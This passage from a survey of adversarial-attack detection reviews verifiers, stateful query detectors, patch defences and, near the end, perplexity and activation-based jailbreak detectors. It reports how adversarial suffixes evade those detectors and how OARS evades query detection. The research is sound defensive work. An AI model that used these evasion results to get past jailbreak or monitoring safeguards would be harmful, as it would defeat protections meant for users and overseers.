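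The verifier did about equally well against two attacks it was not trained on: a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, and a method that starts from AutoAttack's images and refines them with PGD. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that the verifier responds to properties that different L-infinity attacks share. The evidence for this is limited because all three attacks follow gradients within the same perturbation budget, and the two new ones end in nearly the same way as the training attack.

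A Carlini-Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 3.0 was much more successful on CIFAR-10, where the system accepted 96% of the attack's images. The AUC was still 0.65, but at a 5% false-positive rate the verifier caught only 2.7% of attacks, fewer than the 5% it would have caught by flagging images at random.

The size of the perturbation probably matters as much as the change of norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, changes of 8/255 have an L2 size of at most 1.74, so the L2 limit of 3.0 allowed perturbations far larger than any in training. STL-10 photographs are originally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size the training limit of 8/255 allows an L2 size of about 5.2. On STL-10, the system accepted 38% of the L2 attacks, compared with 51% of the PGD attacks.

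### A pattern or a second classifier

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They ran these comparisons as separate experiments, so the full method's results differ slightly from one comparison to the next.

| Part removed | AUC with it | AUC without it | Attacks accepted with it | Attacks accepted without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation signatures | 0.79 | 0.83 | 57% | 51% |
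| Training against informed attacks | 0.82 | 0.01 | 54% | 99.8% |

The signatures record how genuine members of a class differ from impostors inside the network, so they are the part of the method that most resembles a detectable pattern. Leaving them out improved detection on both house numbers and CIFAR-10, though including them improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images. Leaving out the training against informed attacks, by contrast, made the verifier as easy to evade as the simpler detectors.

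This comparison does not test the signatures as a detector, because the method used them only to disguise its training attacks. The disguise may have weakened those attacks by using up part of the perturbation that could have gone into fooling the verifier. But the logistic regression used the classifier's inner activity directly to detect attacks, and 98% of informed attacks evaded it. Neither result suggests that inner activity contains a mark that an attacker has to leave.

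Without the signatures, the method is close to ordinary adversarial training. The verifier has one output per class and learns to correctly label images altered to fool it. Its accuracy on clean images is nearly eight points below the classifier's, and it is weak against larger perturbations, both of which are common results of adversarial training. The verifier has probably become a partly robust classifier, with the system detecting an attack when the verifier disagrees with the more fragile original classifier.

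One could call that disagreement a pattern, like the mismatch between a dog's ears and a cat's texture in the feature account. But it appears only if the verifier still recognises the dog, so a detector can't use it against a perturbation that fools both models equally well.

By Tramèr's accounting, the system has roughly 30% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, which is what remains of 100% after subtracting the false positives (5.6%), the accepted attacks (57%) and the classifier's errors on clean images (7%). By his theorem, that corresponds to a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the best classifier in his audit, which had about 79%. The claim is therefore modest enough to be believable, unlike most of those he examined.

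A robust classifier might also make the verifier unnecessary. The best model in Bunzel's survey is about as accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images as the frozen classifier here, and it keeps 75% accuracy against perturbations of size 8/255 without rejecting any inputs. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the verifier is a small network trained on half of the usual images. A fairer test would replace the verifier with an adversarially trained network of the same size and use the same rejection rule. If that network detected attacks equally well, there would be little reason to think the verifier had learned anything specific to attacks.

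## Query sequences, patches and text, 2017–2026

Patterns are hard to find in the faint noise added to a single image, but some attacks leave far more conspicuous traces. An attacker may send a service thousands of nearly identical images, hold a brightly patterned patch in front of a camera, or add a string of gibberish to a language model prompt. Detectors for these traces often do very well in tests, but an attacker can sometimes cause the same error without leaving the trace.

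### Thousands of similar queries

An attacker who cannot see inside a model cannot compute its gradient, but can estimate it by changing an image slightly, sending it to the model and observing how the output changes. This usually takes hundreds or thousands of queries, nearly all of them variants of one image, which is a pattern ordinary users rarely produce.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for sequences of similar queries instead of judging each image alone. Their system is called stateful because it stores each user's recent queries, in compressed form. It measures the average distance from a new query to its nearest neighbours among the stored ones, and if that distance is too small, the service can close the account. They set the cutoff so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, sent in random order, would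 trigger it.

An attacker can open many accounts, so Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compared each query with everyone's earlier queries. To do this quickly, their system reduces every image to a short fingerprint. For a CIFAR-10 image it works as follows:

1. It sorts each of the 3,072 pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 255, into bands 50 wide, so most small changes make no difference.
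2. It takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, 3,053 runs in all, and converts each into a hash, a number that is always the same for the same run but that an attacker cannot predict.
3. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint.
4. It flags the image if more than 25 of these hashes also appear in any one stored fingerprint.

Suppose only 30 values, scattered over the image, fall into different bands in two queries. Each value belongs to at most 20 runs, so at most 600 hashes change and about 80% stay the same. The fingerprints then share about 40 of their 50 hashes, and Blacklight flags the second query. If 150 values change band, only about 37% of the runs stay the same. The fingerprints then share about 18 hashes, and Blacklight does not flag the query.

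Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four datasets. It detected every attack before the attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, it needed two to six queries to detect four of the attacks and flagged at least 96% of their queries. It needed 28 queries to detect the fifth, the Boundary attack, and flagged 69% of its queries. When the service rejected all flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. The false-positive rate was below 0.1%.

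An attacker can make the queries less alike by adding random noise, but this also weakens the attack. When Li, Shan and colleagues tested this, the attacks succeeded less often, and with the strongest noise none of them worked. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed the defender's trade-off between catching attacks and flagging ordinary images. In their simplest model, the detector rounds each value to the nearest whole number and flags a query that rounds to the same result as an earlier one. With a single value per query and no false alarms, it can catch at most 95% of attack queries if the attacker's noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and at most 38% if the standard deviation is 1. A looser definition of "similar" would catch more attack queries but also flag more ordinary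 images. Tests with Blacklight and a similar system, PIHA, on up to a million photographs showed the same trade-off.

An attack called OARS uses a detection system's rejections to learn how different its queries need to be to avoid detection. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that OARS succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The paper proposes a system that links each query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network. An attack's queries typically spread out around one image, move a step and spread out again, whereas ordinary queries form no such structure. This system reduced the success rate of OARS to 4.08%, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. OARS is older than this defence, so the result is only weak evidence of how the defence would perform against attackers who try to disguise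 the whole sequence.

Similar queries can also be innocent, as when a fixed security camera produces thousands of nearly identical pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) added a second step to distinguish such queries from attacks. The system first collects groups of at least 15 similar queries, using a randomised method related to Blacklight's fingerprints. It then tracks the probability that the model gave to the first image's class across the group. An attacker chooses each query in light of earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift as the attack progresses. The system flags the group if a standard statistical test finds that successive values are correlated.

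The table gives averages over five attacks, for the first 50 queries of each attack sequence.

| System | Attack queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Clean queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries flagged, ImageNet | Clean queries flagged, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, usual settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, retuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-step system | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

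Blacklight's false-positive rate is hundreds of times higher here than in its designers' tests, mainly because 2,000 of the 7,000 clean queries were camera stills. In a separate test on 100 sequences of successive camera pictures, the two-step system flagged none, while Blacklight flagged 96 or more. The two-step system took about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, far fewer than the 20,000 or more that the attacks needed to succeed.

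Lee, Fang and Chang also tested the first step of their system against OARS, which never succeeded within 50,000 queries. But they used only 20 images per dataset. Blacklight also stopped every OARS attack on CIFAR-10 in this test, so it was probably easier than the one in 2024. They did not test an attacker who tries to hide the correlation that the second step measures.

All of these systems detect the similar queries an attacker sends while searching for a perturbation, not the perturbation itself. An attacker who develops the same perturbation on a substitute model sends the service only one image, so there is nothing to compare it with. Chen, Carlini and Wagner stated that their approach cannot detect such attacks by definition, and proposed combining it with adversarial training. Detecting similar queries is still useful, because attacks prepared on a substitute model fail more often.

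### Visible patches

Tramèr's theorem does not cover adversarial patches, such as printed squares on shirts that stop a camera system from detecting the wearer. A patch changes the image strongly but only in a small region, so a defender can look for that region and erase it.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences against adversarial patches under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 attack methods to make 94 types of patch for 11 models that locate people in pictures, then applied the patches to photographs to create 94,000 images. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on average precision, which measures how accurately it finds people. The patches lowered the average score to 30.7. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5, and the weakest of the nine in the main comparison raised it to 56.2.

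Many designers had assumed that patches stand out because of their high-frequency detail. The table shows the scores for two ordinary patches, which look like garish abstract patterns, and two that image generators made to look natural.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (ordinary) | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| T-SEA (ordinary) | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
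| GNAP (natural-looking) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP (natural-looking) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

SAC, a network trained to outline patches, gave almost no protection against the natural-looking ones. These attacks are weaker, so a defence has less damage to repair, but SAC also failed to find them. The overlap between the region it marked and the true patch was 21% for each of the two ordinary patches and about 1% or less for the natural-looking ones.

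Zheng and colleagues found that the two groups of patches had similar amounts of high-frequency detail, so frequency did not explain the difference. But on a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the ordinary patches were close to one another and the natural-looking ones were farther away. This suggests that the defences had learned what familiar patches look like.

Results from training on more varied patches support this explanation. When Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their own collection, average precision rose by about 15 points. For one patch design that was not in the collection, SAC's score rose from 4.2 to 71.3. Another defence improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 on the same design, so varied training patches do not guarantee that a defence will recognise a new one.

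The defences located large patches more accurately than small ones, but the models then found fewer of the people. Erasing a large area can also remove much of the person. In tests with printed patches, PAD, one of the best defences, often mistook people for patches and erased them.

Attackers who knew the defence could substantially weaken most of the methods, though to varying degrees. They evaded one defence, which smooths regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, by making smoother patches. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the network, and Jedi looks for unusually disordered pixels. When attackers suppressed these properties, their patches became less effective. This is some of the better evidence for a trace that an attacker cannot remove without noticeably weakening the patch. However, against attackers who did not know the defence, Zmask and Jedi were among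 the weakest methods, with average scores of 56.7 and 58.9.

PAD and DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model, also resisted attack well. Zheng and colleagues attributed this to PAD's complexity and DIFFender's randomness, which make attacks hard to optimise. These two results are less reassuring because earlier defences that relied on such obstacles had often failed once someone designed a better search method.

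### Improbable text

In 2023 researchers used automated search to create jailbreaks called adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters that make a language model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to the request. Many of them read as gibberish, which suggested they would be easy to detect.

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it. Perplexity summarises how improbable a whole text is:

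perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability of each token. If every token has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. If every token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it is 10,000. But suppose 90 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10 come before a suffix of 10 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000. The perplexity of the whole text is only about 20, because the suffix makes up just a tenth of the average. Many filters therefore also measure short stretches separately, which is called windowed perplexity.

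*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reported that perplexity filters caught all the adversarial prompts found by automated search in its main test, but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. According to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), Alon and Kamfonas likewise found in 2023 that relying on perplexity alone could cause many false positives.

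How well perplexity reveals an attack depends on both the attack and the ordinary text around it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that perplexity worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. It also warned of false alarms on computer code, web addresses and mathematics, which are naturally improbable. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured the perplexity of adversarial documents in three collections. The AUC was 0.76 in one and 0.55, close to chance, in another. In a collection of financial texts it was 0.20, worse than chance, because the adversarial documents were generally more fluent than the genuine ones.

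In November 2026, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, in *Beyond AUROC*, tested windowed perplexity and four detectors that examine a language model's internal activity, using four open models and twelve families of jailbreak. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, based on 200 prompts from a curated collection, then ran the detectors on prompts that real users had sent to chatbots.

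The detectors flagged far more than 5% of these. MTK, which compares a model's internal activity on a prompt with its activity on known harmless and harmful prompts, had a false-positive rate of 12% to 27%, depending on the model. Windowed perplexity had a rate of 12% to 17%. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. A threshold set from 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. At the observed rates, almost every flag would be false where attacks are rare.

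Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false-positive rates back to about 5%, but the detectors then missed many attacks. Windowed perplexity caught all the prompts in one family of suffix attacks on three of the four models and 25% of them on the fourth. Its average detection rate across all twelve families was only 12% to 25%.

MTK had almost the opposite weakness. On Llama-3, it caught only 0.2% of prompts in that same suffix family, even though its AUC was 0.92. Tehabsim and colleagues then added suffixes of this kind to 850 different harmful requests. MTK caught 97% of the requests without the suffixes but only 0.7% with them. Although the suffixes were obvious in the text, they had made the model's internal activity look more ordinary.

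Small changes in the threshold could greatly change how many attacks a detector caught. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of attacks in the suffix family at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because their scores lay close together just below the first threshold. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

Adding examples of the missed suffix attack to MTK's reference prompts raised detection of that family on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change reduced their average from 47% to under 10% and did not improve detection of the suffix attack. The detector had not found a general sign of a jailbreak that more examples would refine.

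These tests used published jailbreaks that were not designed to evade the detectors. Attackers who adapt to such detectors can make them even less effective.

### Attackers who need no small perturbation

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned whether real attackers have any reason to keep their changes small. They looked for a real system that an attacker could fool only by making changes a person would not notice, and found no convincing example. Subtle changes can help an attacker avoid suspicion for longer, but they are seldom required.

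A detector for small perturbations would be irrelevant to three kinds of attack. People who illegally stream a boxing match need to evade software that recognises the broadcast, and they can do this by cropping the picture, which their viewers will tolerate. Spammers compose images from scratch, so there is no clean original to measure a perturbation against. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, which is easier than designing a subtle pattern and works in any lighting.

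An attacker may not need to change the input at all. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey mislabels about one clean image in 16. These images contain no perturbation for a detector to find.

They also tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST model, then the best defence against small changes to each pixel. When they altered only the background and left the digit clearly readable, the model's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew lines at random across the digits, which typically took six attempts to cause an error.

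Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, partly disagreed with the emphasis on ordinary errors. He argued that it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and transfer it to other models. By that standard, small perturbations remain a serious weakness, because the fast gradient sign method finds errors in most undefended models with almost no computation.

Gilmer and colleagues saw a use for detectors that recognise only known attacks. If the attacker has to choose a method first and cannot adjust it to the defence, the defender can collect examples and learn their pattern. Their example was a spam filter designed to catch deliberately misspelled words. It could not stop every kind of spam, but it made practical sense because many spammers were using that trick at the time.
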